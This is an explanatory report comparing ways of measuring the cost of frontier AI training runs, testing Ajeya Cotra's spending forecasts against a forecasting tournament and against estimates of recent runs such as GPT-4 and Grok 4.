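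Outlay is between ten and a hundred times amortized cost because a single run uses up only a small share of the chips' purchase price. A 100-day run on new chips uses up about 9%, so the outlay is 11 times the amortized cost. A 30-day run on two-year-old chips uses up 1.4%, so the outlay is about 70 times the amortized cost. For GPT-4, the outlay was $800 million and the amortized cost was $40 million, a factor of 20.

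The earlier *Report on Frontier Model Training* (2023) put the cost of GPT-4 at $500 million. It also calculated that renting the hardware for the final run on a long lease would have cost about $60 million. The report used the higher figure because its aim was to estimate the investment needed to produce a frontier model. A rough estimate of the hardware's purchase price also came to $500 million.

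Outlay in this sense still excludes the data center that houses the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The other $14 billion, almost half the cost of the hardware, pays for land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment.

### One cluster under all three measures

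Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 200,000 chips that cost $50,000 each, including servers and network. That number of chips is realistic, since Colossus 1, the data center built in 2024 to train Elon Musk's Grok models, holds about 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Fortune.

1. The outlay is 200,000 × $50,000, or $10 billion.
2. The run takes 200,000 × 2,400 hours, or 480 million chip-hours.
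3. If the chips are new, the amortized cost of the hardware is $10 billion × (2,400 ÷ 8,760) × 0.32, or about $880 million. If the chips came out nine months before the run, it is about $690 million.
4. Electricity adds about $50 million. At $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, the cluster has a capacity of a third of a gigawatt. Epoch AI, in a model of a large American data center, assumes 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% average use and 14% overhead.
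5. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting the same chips for the run costs $1.2 billion.

Recent prices can replace the invented ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a price of just over $5.6 billion for nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks, or about $35,000 per chip at 72 chips per rack. In September 2026, IntuitionLabs collected estimates of $3 million to $5 million for a rack of the newer GB300 chips, or $42,000 to $69,000 per chip. Sarı gives a median posted rent of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for the newest group of chips, which includes Nvidia's B200 and B300.

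The table compares GPT-4 with the invented cluster at both sets of prices. Amortized costs include electricity.

| | GPT-4 | Invented cluster | Same cluster, recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $40 million | $0.7–0.9 billion | $0.5–1.3 billion |
| Cloud rental cost | $60–80 million | $1.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Capital outlay | $500–800 million | $10 billion | $7–14 billion |

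The upper rental figure for GPT-4 is simply twice its amortized cost, in line with the average gap between the two measures.

The $2.6 billion is probably more than a developer would pay, because the posted price is for customers who rent on demand, and someone who wants 200,000 chips for years can negotiate. But $2.50 an hour now looks low for the newest hardware. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that a GB300 costs its owner $2.60 to $2.90 per hour of use. A large customer would therefore probably pay between $2.50 and $5.45 an hour, which puts the cost of the run between $1.2 billion and $2.6 billion.

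One public contract covers a cluster of about this size, but it doesn't narrow the range. Anthropic pays SpaceX nearly $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to a SpaceX securities filing whose figures Anthropic confirmed to Techopedia. ActuIA divides this by the number of chips in Colossus 1 and gets about $7.78 per chip-hour, which is too high because Anthropic is also getting capacity in a second data center, Colossus 2. The contract also reserves capacity around the clock, whether or not Anthropic uses it.

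Amortized cost depends heavily on how long the owner expects the hardware to last. Epoch AI converts the purchase price into equal yearly payments that also cover the cost of capital, which Cottier's formula leaves out. For servers and network, each payment is 24% of the price, so the invented run would cost about $660 million before electricity and buildings. In the same model, a one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year in total. That rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

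The hypothetical run costs $1.4 billion under the two-year straight-line amortization that Epoch AI used in 2023, more than renting the chips at $2.50 an hour. Amortized cost is therefore lower than rental cost only if the owner can expect to use the chips for long enough.

### What the measures leave out

All three measures leave out the experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning around the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times the final run's computation, with a median of 2.2.

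The evidence for this range is limited. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone took at least 14% as much computation as the main run. Smaller BLOOM models accounted for about 63% of that project's computation, and OPT's developers estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The paper estimates an amortized hardware cost of $90 million for all of GPT-4's development, compared with $40 million for the final run.

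Staff costs are the other large omission. In the four models the paper examines (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), researchers and engineers account for 29% to 49% of development cost if equity counts as pay, and 19% to 33% if it doesn't. These are rough estimates. For most of the models, the paper takes the list of contributors, assumes that a typical contributor spent a fifth of full-time hours on the model, and applies a median compensation of $330,000 a year. Gemini Ultra has the highest percentage, partly because Google credited 941 people and partly because Google's own chips are cheap, which lowers the hardware cost.

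Hardware makes up 47% to 64% of development cost in the four models, so $90 million of hardware implies a total of $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4. That is roughly four times the amortized cost of the final run but far below the outlay.

Computing has since become the main expense for at least one large developer. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing. That leaves at most 30% for staff. The computing figure includes the cost of serving customers, so this percentage isn't directly comparable with the staff shares of the four models.

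All the paper's estimates, including those for a model's whole development, exclude the cost of acquiring data. Cotra's forecast also excludes data, staff and experiments, so these omissions don't distort a comparison with her figures, but they do matter for working out what it takes to become a frontier developer.

The measures also differ in how they account for later use of the chips. After 100 days, the company in the example can use the same cluster to train another model or serve customers. Amortized cost includes only the run's own 100 days of use, whereas outlay includes the full $10 billion. If a developer trains three models in a row on one cluster, adding up their outlays counts the same chips three times, a problem that adding up their amortized costs avoids.

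### Which measure shows the financial risk

Outlay is the best guide to how much a developer or its backers could lose. Someone has to commit the $10 billion before the run starts, when no one knows how good the model will be. The amortized figure of $0.9 billion assumes that the chips will be useful afterward, which is reasonable if one model disappoints but demand for AI stays strong. If demand collapses, every owner has spare chips at the same time, and their value falls much faster than 28% a year.

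According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits.

Renting avoids this risk only if the lease is short. A three-year lease on the hypothetical cluster at $2.50 an hour costs $13 billion, more than buying the hardware, even though the training run accounts for only $1.2 billion of that. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX add up to nearly $45 billion over three years. For a developer with a commitment like that, the total cost of the lease is a better measure of risk than the rent for any one run.

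### Which measure fits Cotra's forecast

Cotra priced computation at the cost of renting chips, so her spending figure is a rental cost. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that this method is attractive because a rental price already combines all the costs, and a forecaster doesn't have to estimate each one. Since Cotra later noted that large companies pay well below her original rental price, the closest match to her figure is the rent a large customer would negotiate, not the posted rate.

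In Cotra's model, spending and FLOP per dollar must count cost the same way. If someone enters the hypothetical cluster's $10 billion outlay as spending but uses a rental price for computation, the model's estimate of the run's computation is more than eight times the actual amount. With the amortized cost of $0.9 billion as spending, the estimate is about a quarter too low.

Growth rates depend much less on the choice of cost measure than dollar amounts do. Cottier and colleagues find that amortized cost grew 2.4-fold a year, while rental cost and outlay both grew 2.5-fold. Any of the three can therefore be used to check Cotra's projected growth rate, as long as the whole series uses the same one. Her $1 billion starting value and her ceiling are dollar amounts, so checking them requires rental costs.

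The measure also changes the date at which spending passes a given amount. If GPT-4's costs in March 2023 are the starting point and the paper's growth rates continue, the largest run passes $1 billion

- in mid-2023 by outlay,
- around the end of 2025 by rental cost, and
- around the end of 2026 by amortized cost.

These dates are extrapolated from a trend, not taken from actual runs. According to Poleg, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 had an amortized cost only about ten times GPT-4's. That is below the trend, though the database covers only some models.

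The gap between the dates widens if spending grows more slowly. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, a twofold difference between measures shifts the date by about nine and a half months, and a 20-fold difference shifts it by 3.4 years. If spending doubles every two years, as Cotra expected after 2025, the same differences shift the date by two years and almost nine years, respectively.

Comparing forecasts for 2030 directly can be misleading. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) measures investment in the largest run by the purchase price of its hardware. Its median scenario has a $200 billion cluster by 2030, about 35 times the $5.7 billion that Cotra's curve gives with a two-year doubling time and a sharp cap. But in the invented example, rent for the run was 12% of the outlay. At that ratio, a 100-day run on a $200 billion cluster costs about $24 billion,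 roughly four times Cotra's figure before adjusting for inflation. Epoch's conservative scenario, a $30 billion cluster, comes to $3.6 billion, less than Cotra's figure.

The same conversion makes Cotra's ceiling look much more demanding. If the 2025 ceiling of $243 billion is the rent for a 100-day run, the hardware would cost about $2 trillion to buy. If the same rent covers a full year, the hardware would cost about $550 billion, more than twice the ceiling.

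## Why spending was projected to reach $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040

Cotra projected spending up to 2025 by extending its recent growth and checking that companies could pay. For 2040, she estimated how much money a large technology company could raise and how much of it would go into a single run. The two-year doubling time is just the growth rate that connects $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040.

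### From $1 million to $1 billion

To reach $1 billion by 2025, spending on the largest run had to double about every six months, which Cotra considered consistent with the recent pace. As evidence of that pace, Hadshar cites OpenAI's 2018 analysis of the largest runs, which found a doubling time of about three and a half months. A later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months.

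However, both analyses measured computation rather than spending. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a developer whose runs double in size every six months needs to double its spending only every seven and a half months. Spending that starts at $1 million at the beginning of 2020 would reach about $260 million by the beginning of 2025, or tens of billions under OpenAI's faster trend. Cotra's $1 billion lies between these figures, and the $260 million, which comes from the analysis with more data, is close to her conservative forecast of $300 million.

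The largest companies could easily afford a $1 billion training run. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, so the run would have cost less than 1% of that. Cotra argued that deep learning had caused enough excitement for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a single model, even before they had much to sell. They would need only promising research results or products of very modest value to justify the spending.

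This too supports $300 million better than $1 billion. The remaining factor of about three has to come from something else, such as revenue or competition. Investors later funded training well ahead of revenue. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer told a court that the company had spent more than $10 billion on training models and had earned half that amount from them. The sum covers all of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show what any single run cost.

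In August 2022, Cotra thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was slightly less likely than she had before. A market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Her doubt about spending was a small part of a broader update to her forecasts, which moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier.

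### From company finances to $100 billion

Cotra's argument for 2040 concerns a company that already pays for billion-dollar runs and hopes to train a transformative model. Her reasoning, as Hadshar quotes it, goes as follows:

1. The largest AI companies each had between $50 billion and somewhat more than $100 billion in cash. A few executives could commit tens of billions of it to a sufficiently lucrative project.
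2. Such companies' market value was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. They could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of that, which adds $100 billion to $500 billion.
3. If AI keeps progressing, these companies will make up a larger share of the economy by 2040, and lenders and investors will offer them more.
4. One company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model by about 2040.
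5. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for the final run.
6. That leaves about $100 billion for the final run.

The table works through the ranges in these steps, leaving out the growth in step 3.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Borrowing | $100 billion | $500 billion |
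| Whole project | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| Project cost as a multiple of the final run | 10 | 2 |
| Final run | $15 billion | $300 billion |
| Doubling time from $1 billion in 2025 to this amount in 2040 | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |

The geometric midpoint of the range for the final run is $67 billion. If the companies grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year for 20 years, the midpoint rises to about $120 billion. So $100 billion is a fair summary of Cotra's ranges, though the highest cost they allow for the run is 20 times the lowest.

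Much of the spread comes from the ratio in step 5. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing GPT-4 cost roughly four times as much as its final run. A ratio of four narrows the range to between $38 billion and $150 billion. This estimate covers only one model, and the ratio could be different in 2040, but four is well inside the range Cotra guessed.

The assumption about borrowing is weaker. Borrowing supplies two thirds of the money at the low end and five sixths at the high end, but Cotra chose the 10% to 50% range by judgment, not from examples of similar loans. She recognized that a company could hardly borrow more than its market value for "a single risky venture". But a lender earns only interest if the model succeeds and could lose the whole loan if it fails, so even 50% seems optimistic unless the company has other profits to repay the loan. If shareholders thought the project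 reckless, the company's market value would also fall, and it could borrow less.

Earlier training runs would also use up cash that a company could otherwise spend on the 2040 run. If the company trains a new model every two years and each run costs twice as much as the last, the runs before 2040 cost nearly as much in total as the $100 billion run. Cotra's calculation doesn't include the company's yearly earnings, which could pay for those earlier runs if the business stays profitable.

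The cost of hardware is a bigger problem. In the example of a 100-day run on 200,000 chips, renting the chips cost 12% as much as buying them would have. At that ratio, a $100 billion run needs about $830 billion of hardware, which is more than the whole project budget even at the high end. If the run lasts a full year, the hardware costs about $230 billion. Astral Codex Ten points out that Cotra's forecast left out the length of training runs. A company could still manage a shorter run if it rented the chips, or if it bought them and used them for other work over several years. Either way, someone must finance far more than $100 billion of equipment.

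These steps estimate what a company could spend. To estimate what it would choose to spend, Cotra relied on the enormous incentive a transformative model would provide. Hadshar, in a personal assessment separate from her work with the Forecasting Research Institute, thought such a clear incentive was an upper bound, not a median. Executives may have good reason to think the next model will be better without knowing whether it will transform the economy.

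Cotra expected less spending if transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s. Discussing her 2022 update, she wrote that developers would by then be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to increase that quickly. She put the chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion at about 15%.

Cotra's estimate for 2040 doesn't depend on her estimate for 2025. If the largest run of 2025 costs $300 million and a company can still afford $100 billion in 2040, spending has to double every 1.8 years. But Cotra's spreadsheet takes the starting value and the doubling time as inputs, so entering $300 million and keeping the two-year doubling time also cuts projected spending in 2040 by more than half, even though the companies' finances haven't changed.

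### The tournament's forecast

The main contrary forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on existential risks, including AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and summarized their reasons. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question relevant to Cotra's model, and too few AI specialists did for Hadshar to analyze them separately.

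In one question, superforecasters predicted how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, and a typical superforecaster saw only a 5% chance of more than $70 million. Hadshar derived the doubling time of 8.4 years from the medians for 2024 and 2050, which implies a 2050 median of about $300 million.

The median forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, so the forecasters expected spending to double about every four years until then and every 12 or 13 years afterward. The average doubling time was 8.4 years, but steady growth at that rate would give just $57 million in 2030.

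This difference led to a mistake in one of the harshest criticisms of the forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had reviewed Hadshar's comparison, calculated that even the most aggressive forecasters expected a training run to cost only $140 million in 2032. He had extrapolated from Hadshar's doubling time instead of using the forecasters' answers. Josh Rosenberg, who managed the comparison, told him that their high-end figure for 2030 was $250 million. Kokotajlo apologized but still thought the criticism was basically correct, because the median of $100 million for 2030 was not far above the cost of the most expensive run at the time.

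Kokotajlo also pointed out that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing. Even the corrected high-end forecast for 2030 is only half that computing budget. Money was therefore available, though a developer has to spread such a budget over several years and many experiments. Another reader defended the forecasts as low but not ridiculous, because the participants made them before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's much larger investment in OpenAI, and before outsiders knew much about GPT-4.

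### Why the forecasters expected slow growth

The forecasters disagreed mainly about which figure to start from. Those with low forecasts multiplied the cost of recent runs by a modest factor, while those with high forecasts started, as Cotra did, from what companies or governments could pay and assumed that developers would scale up quickly toward that amount.

Recent costs seemed to support the cautious approach. One team thought the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and put AlphaZero (2017) in the same range as PaLM (2022). Another team noted that if the growth OpenAI described in 2018 had continued, the largest run would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, and $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's total budget. The team was right that this trend could not last, but that rules out only extremely fast growth. Spending could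 still grow at any rate between doubling every few months and doubling every eight years.

Part of the plateau may also have come from bad data, because the forecasters may have relied on an old estimate for AlphaZero that Epoch AI has since cut drastically.

Several teams expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models to hold costs down, and one thought costs might fall after 2030. This would be right if developers wanted a model of fixed ability at the lowest cost. But a company that wants a better model than its competitors has a reason to spend the savings on a larger run. Some forecasters did cite strong competition between wealthy companies as a reason for higher spending.

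A shortage of data was another reason for caution. DeepMind's 2022 work on its language model Chinchilla had shown that developers were training models on too little text for their size. One team inferred that there would not be enough data for models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Yet developers can also use more computation by training on more data. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over 30 times as much as GPT-3.

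Cost-cutting at Meta and Google in 2022 was another reason to expect slow growth in spending. Some forecasters suspected that researchers had been spending for status, and that companies would soon stop paying for it. Others thought that companies had spent too little a few years earlier but were now reaching diminishing returns. These arguments are plausible for a year or two after a downturn, but they give little reason to expect slow growth until 2050.

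Two arguments supported a low forecast for a single run even if total spending on AI grew rapidly to enormous sums. The first was that developers might build systems out of separately trained parts, or keep improving a model bit by bit, so that no single run would be very expensive. One forecaster suggested that by 2050 it might not make sense to speak of a single experiment. The second was that developers avoid runs longer than a few months, so the size of the largest data center limits how much they can spend on a single run. The $830 billion of hardware poses the same difficulty for Cotra's 2040 figure.

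Forecasters thought spending could be high because they expected developers to reinvest as AI earned more money. They also considered that a national or international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or competition between the United States and China, could raise spending. One forecast included extremely large sums because AI might make the economy grow explosively.

Spending soon exceeded the low forecasts. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and the final run cost more than the median forecast for 2024, whether measured by amortized or rental cost. By July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had an amortized cost of about $400 million, more than the median forecast for 2050.

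The tournament's other forecasts about AI were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual results on these four an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts gave them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than simply extending the current trend. This is a reason to distrust the modest multipliers in the spending forecasts, although a forecaster would still have had to choose which trend to extend.

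### What these forecasts do to Cotra's model

Hadshar entered the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's estimate of the training requirement. The table gives the resulting probability that the computation for a transformative model is affordable by each date. The high-end row combines high values for spending and algorithmic progress with low chip prices, and the low-end row does the reverse.

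| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guesses | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, high end | 6% | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, low end | 1% | 7% | 31% |

Hadshar treats the outer rows as roughly a 90% confidence interval. But if the inputs vary independently, they are unlikely to all reach their extremes at once, so the true interval is narrower. The experts' answers gave similar results to the superforecasters', except that the experts' high-end inputs raised the probability for 2050 to 51%, slightly above Cotra's.

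The growth rate of spending matters most. In the smooth version of Cotra's curve, with her starting value of $1 billion and doubling time of 2.5 years, the largest run of 2050 costs $340 billion. Changing only the starting value to $35 million reduces that to about $34 billion, because rapid growth makes up for part of the lower start. Changing only the doubling time to 8.4 years reduces it to about $8 billion. Making both changes reduces it to $275 million.

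The next largest cause is the price of computation, which the superforecasters expected to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms. Their answers implied that the computation needed for a given result would halve every 1.6 years, compared with 2 to 3.5 years in her model. But the question they answered was about image recognition, a narrow task on which Cotra expected faster progress than on the work a transformative model would have to do.

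The forecasters did not endorse the model or the 20%. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, whereas Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world GDP grows by more than 15%, and affordable computation alone doesn't guarantee such growth. Even so, a gap this large suggests that most of them would have rejected other parts of Cotra's model, such as her estimate of how much computation is needed.

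Kokotajlo considered the estimate of the training requirement far more important than anything the tournament had covered. He got a median date of about 2030 by using a requirement he found reasonable and keeping Cotra's other inputs. Hadshar agreed that the requirement mattered more, but replied that the tournament's inputs still delayed the median by about 40 years for anyone who accepted Cotra's requirement.

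Another participant in the discussion observed that the tournament's inputs would also make Kokotajlo's dates later, since spending would hardly grow, but added that forecasters who accepted Kokotajlo's low requirement would probably have predicted higher spending too. Companies have more reason to pay for a transformative model if it seems only a few years away. Hadshar's calculation can't capture this connection because it changes spending while holding the requirement fixed.

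*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* applies the same tournament forecasts to a later Epoch AI model. That model estimates the training requirement from scaling laws rather than biology. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with computation. With Epoch AI's default inputs, which extend past trends, the model gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036.

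Hadshar thought Cotra had been a bit too aggressive about 2025 and the tournament's forecasters much too conservative. She based this on each side's arguments, not on new research, and disclosed that she had been working with the tournament's organizers. Her best guess for the largest run of 2025 was $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative and central forecasts. She largely ignored the tournament's growth rate because its near-term forecasts had been so wrong, and she lengthened Cotra's doubling time to three years. Under these assumptions, a run costs about $21 billion in 2040, a fifth of Cotra's figure. Her full set of inputs still gave a 53% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050, higher than Cotra's 46%, because she also assumed cheaper computation and faster algorithmic progress.

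## What frontier training runs have cost since 2022

Training costs rose steeply once the lull of 2018 to 2021 had ended. The standard measurement comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which covers 41 models published between October 2015 and December 2023. Each of them ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models at its release. Their amortized cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. (Epoch AI's own page about the work gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, which makes no practical difference.)

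Individual models vary widely around this trend, and release date explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Google's models lower the growth rate, which is about threefold a year when models trained on TPUs are excluded. The trend describes the ten largest models, while Cotra forecast only the single largest, so the two could diverge if one company spent far more than the rest.

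Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4, the most expensive run in their data, which cost $40 million in March 2023. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At the two ends of the growth rate's confidence interval, that date would be spring 2026 or late 2027. Their data stop in 2023, so later runs can be used to test the trend.

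### The largest known runs

The largest known training run since 2022 produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3. It separately estimates that the run used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Epoch AI based the chip-hour figure on known details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up for Grok 4.

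The best estimate for OpenAI is Epoch AI's figure for the combined cloud cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released from April 2024 to March 2025. OpenAI owned hardly any chips at the time, so the rental cost was close to its real cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the total at about $480 million, or 9.6% of a $5 billion research budget. GPT-4.5 was one of those models, so its final run cost less than the total.

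Denain and Wu also examined MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their computing bills when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They estimated that the final runs for a year of releases cost MiniMax about $32 million and Z.ai about $27 million.

| Release date | Run | Cost | Measure |
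|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | $3.2 million | Amortized, chips only |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $40 million | Amortized |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about $80 million | Rental, at twice the amortized cost |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $800 million | Outlay |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | $30 million | Amortized |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | All OpenAI releases, including GPT-4.5 | $480 million | Rental |
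| October 2024 to September 2025 | All Z.ai releases | $27 million | Rental |
| January to December 2025 | All MiniMax releases | $32 million | Rental |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | $490 million | About $2 per chip-hour |
| Up to July 2026 | Costliest run in Epoch AI's database | about $400 million | Amortized, in 2023 dollars |

The figure of $2 per chip-hour for Grok 4 is plausible both as a rental price and as an owner's cost. At Denain and Wu's range of rental prices, Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would cost between $370 million and $740 million. For an owner who paid $50,000 per new chip, including servers and network, depreciation and electricity would come to a little under $2 per chip-hour. The last row of the table is probably also Grok 4, since $490 million in 2025 dollars is about $460 million in 2023 dollars.

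The estimates of chip-hours and FLOP are hard to reconcile, though. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would require the chips to average 57% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for most training. xAI may have used less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, or one of the estimates may be wrong. If the FLOP count is right and the chips averaged 35% of peak speed, the run took 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million at the same hourly price.

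Grok 4 cost somewhat more than the trend implied. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $300 million in July 2025 and $730 million in July 2026. But in July 2026 the record in Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data was still about $400 million. Developers' computing budgets kept growing fast, so some more expensive runs are probably missing from these data.

Executives have named much larger sums. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the journalist Ezra Klein that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and as much as $10 billion within the next two years. Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, says a frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion to train, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

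Amodei's figure of $1 billion for 2024 looks at least twice too high for a final run, since it is double the cost of all OpenAI's final runs for a year of releases. Anthropic also could not easily have paid for such a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's total spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If that spending grew at a constant rate, it was about $1.7 billion in 2024, and a $1 billion run would have taken more than half of it.

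Both remarks fit the independent estimates better if they include the cost of the research that leads up to a model. OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, which is the top of Patel's range. If a tenth of Patel's $3 billion to $5 billion goes to the final training run, that run costs $300 million to $500 million, close to the estimate for Grok 4. Patel sells equipment to the companies that build AI data centers, so his figure deserves less weight than an estimate with a published method.

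### Where the rest of the computing goes

A developer's computing bill has two main parts, research and serving customers. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 bill into $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. The $4.1 billion covers all research. Most of such a budget goes to experiments at various scales, generating training data, models the company never releases, and testing ideas before the final run.

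The final run's share was small at all three companies Denain and Wu examined:

| | Research computing | Share of final runs | Research computing per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

These shares are imprecise. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is somewhat too high because its research budget leaves out hardware the company owns.

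Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because a company that can read others' papers or train on a better model's output needs fewer experiments of its own. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

All three ratios are higher than Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4. That range covers work on one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers did in a year, including basic research and failed projects. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they account for a larger share of spending than of FLOP.

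OpenAI's ratio is already at the top of Cotra's two-to-tenfold range, even before counting staff and data. If a tenth of a $150 billion to $600 billion project goes to the final run, that run costs $15 billion to $60 billion, which is less than Cotra's estimate of $100 billion in 2040. The ratio might be lower for a project with a single goal, since a company's yearly budget supports many models at once.

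Company budgets also give a rough idea of what unreported runs could have cost. In the table, final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of research computing. If that range holds at every company, Anthropic's final runs of 2025 would have cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion in total, so no single run could have cost $1 billion.

OpenAI had more money. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025. If OpenAI devotes 60% of its computing spending to research, as Anthropic did, its final training runs would have cost $1 billion to $2.3 billion in 2025 and would cost $3 billion to $7 billion in 2026. A billion-dollar run was therefore possible in 2025 if OpenAI concentrated its spending on one model, and one is likely in 2026.

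Anthropic probably reached this range in 2026 too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the company's spending for the first half of the year, and Epoch AI puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. At the same proportions as before, the nine-month total of about $19 billion would include $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion for final training runs. These calculations assume that the proportions from earlier years still hold, but they could easily be wrong if developers have changed how they train models.

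### What counts as one run

Developers now train frontier models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text or other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the successful behavior more likely. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), xAI used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, which no company had done before.

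A dollar buys fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model has to generate each attempt before it can be trained on it, and chips run well below their peak speed during generation. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training.

Suppose a developer splits a budget equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and chips run at 25% of peak in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then accounts for only 29% of the FLOP, and the whole run gets 30% fewer FLOP per dollar than pre-training alone would. FLOP per dollar in Cotra's model therefore depends on the training method as well as on the price of chips.

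Staged training also makes it less clear where a run begins and ends. A developer might spend $300 million pre-training a base model and then release three versions of it, each after another $200 million of reinforcement learning. The latest version would have cost $500 million in total if every version started from the base model, or $900 million if each continued from the one before. In either case, the new computation since the previous release would have cost $200 million, and the longest continuous computation, the pre-training, would have cost $300 million.

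Defining a run as one continuous computation doesn't make clear whether to count a base model's training and the later training built on it together. Cotra wanted to know how much computation a transformative model would need in total, which favors the cumulative figure. Denain and Wu include both stages but count a shared base model only once, which makes sense for a company's yearly spending but not for the cost of a particular model. Cottier and colleagues left out models that were fine-tuned versions of others in the data, to avoid counting costs twice.

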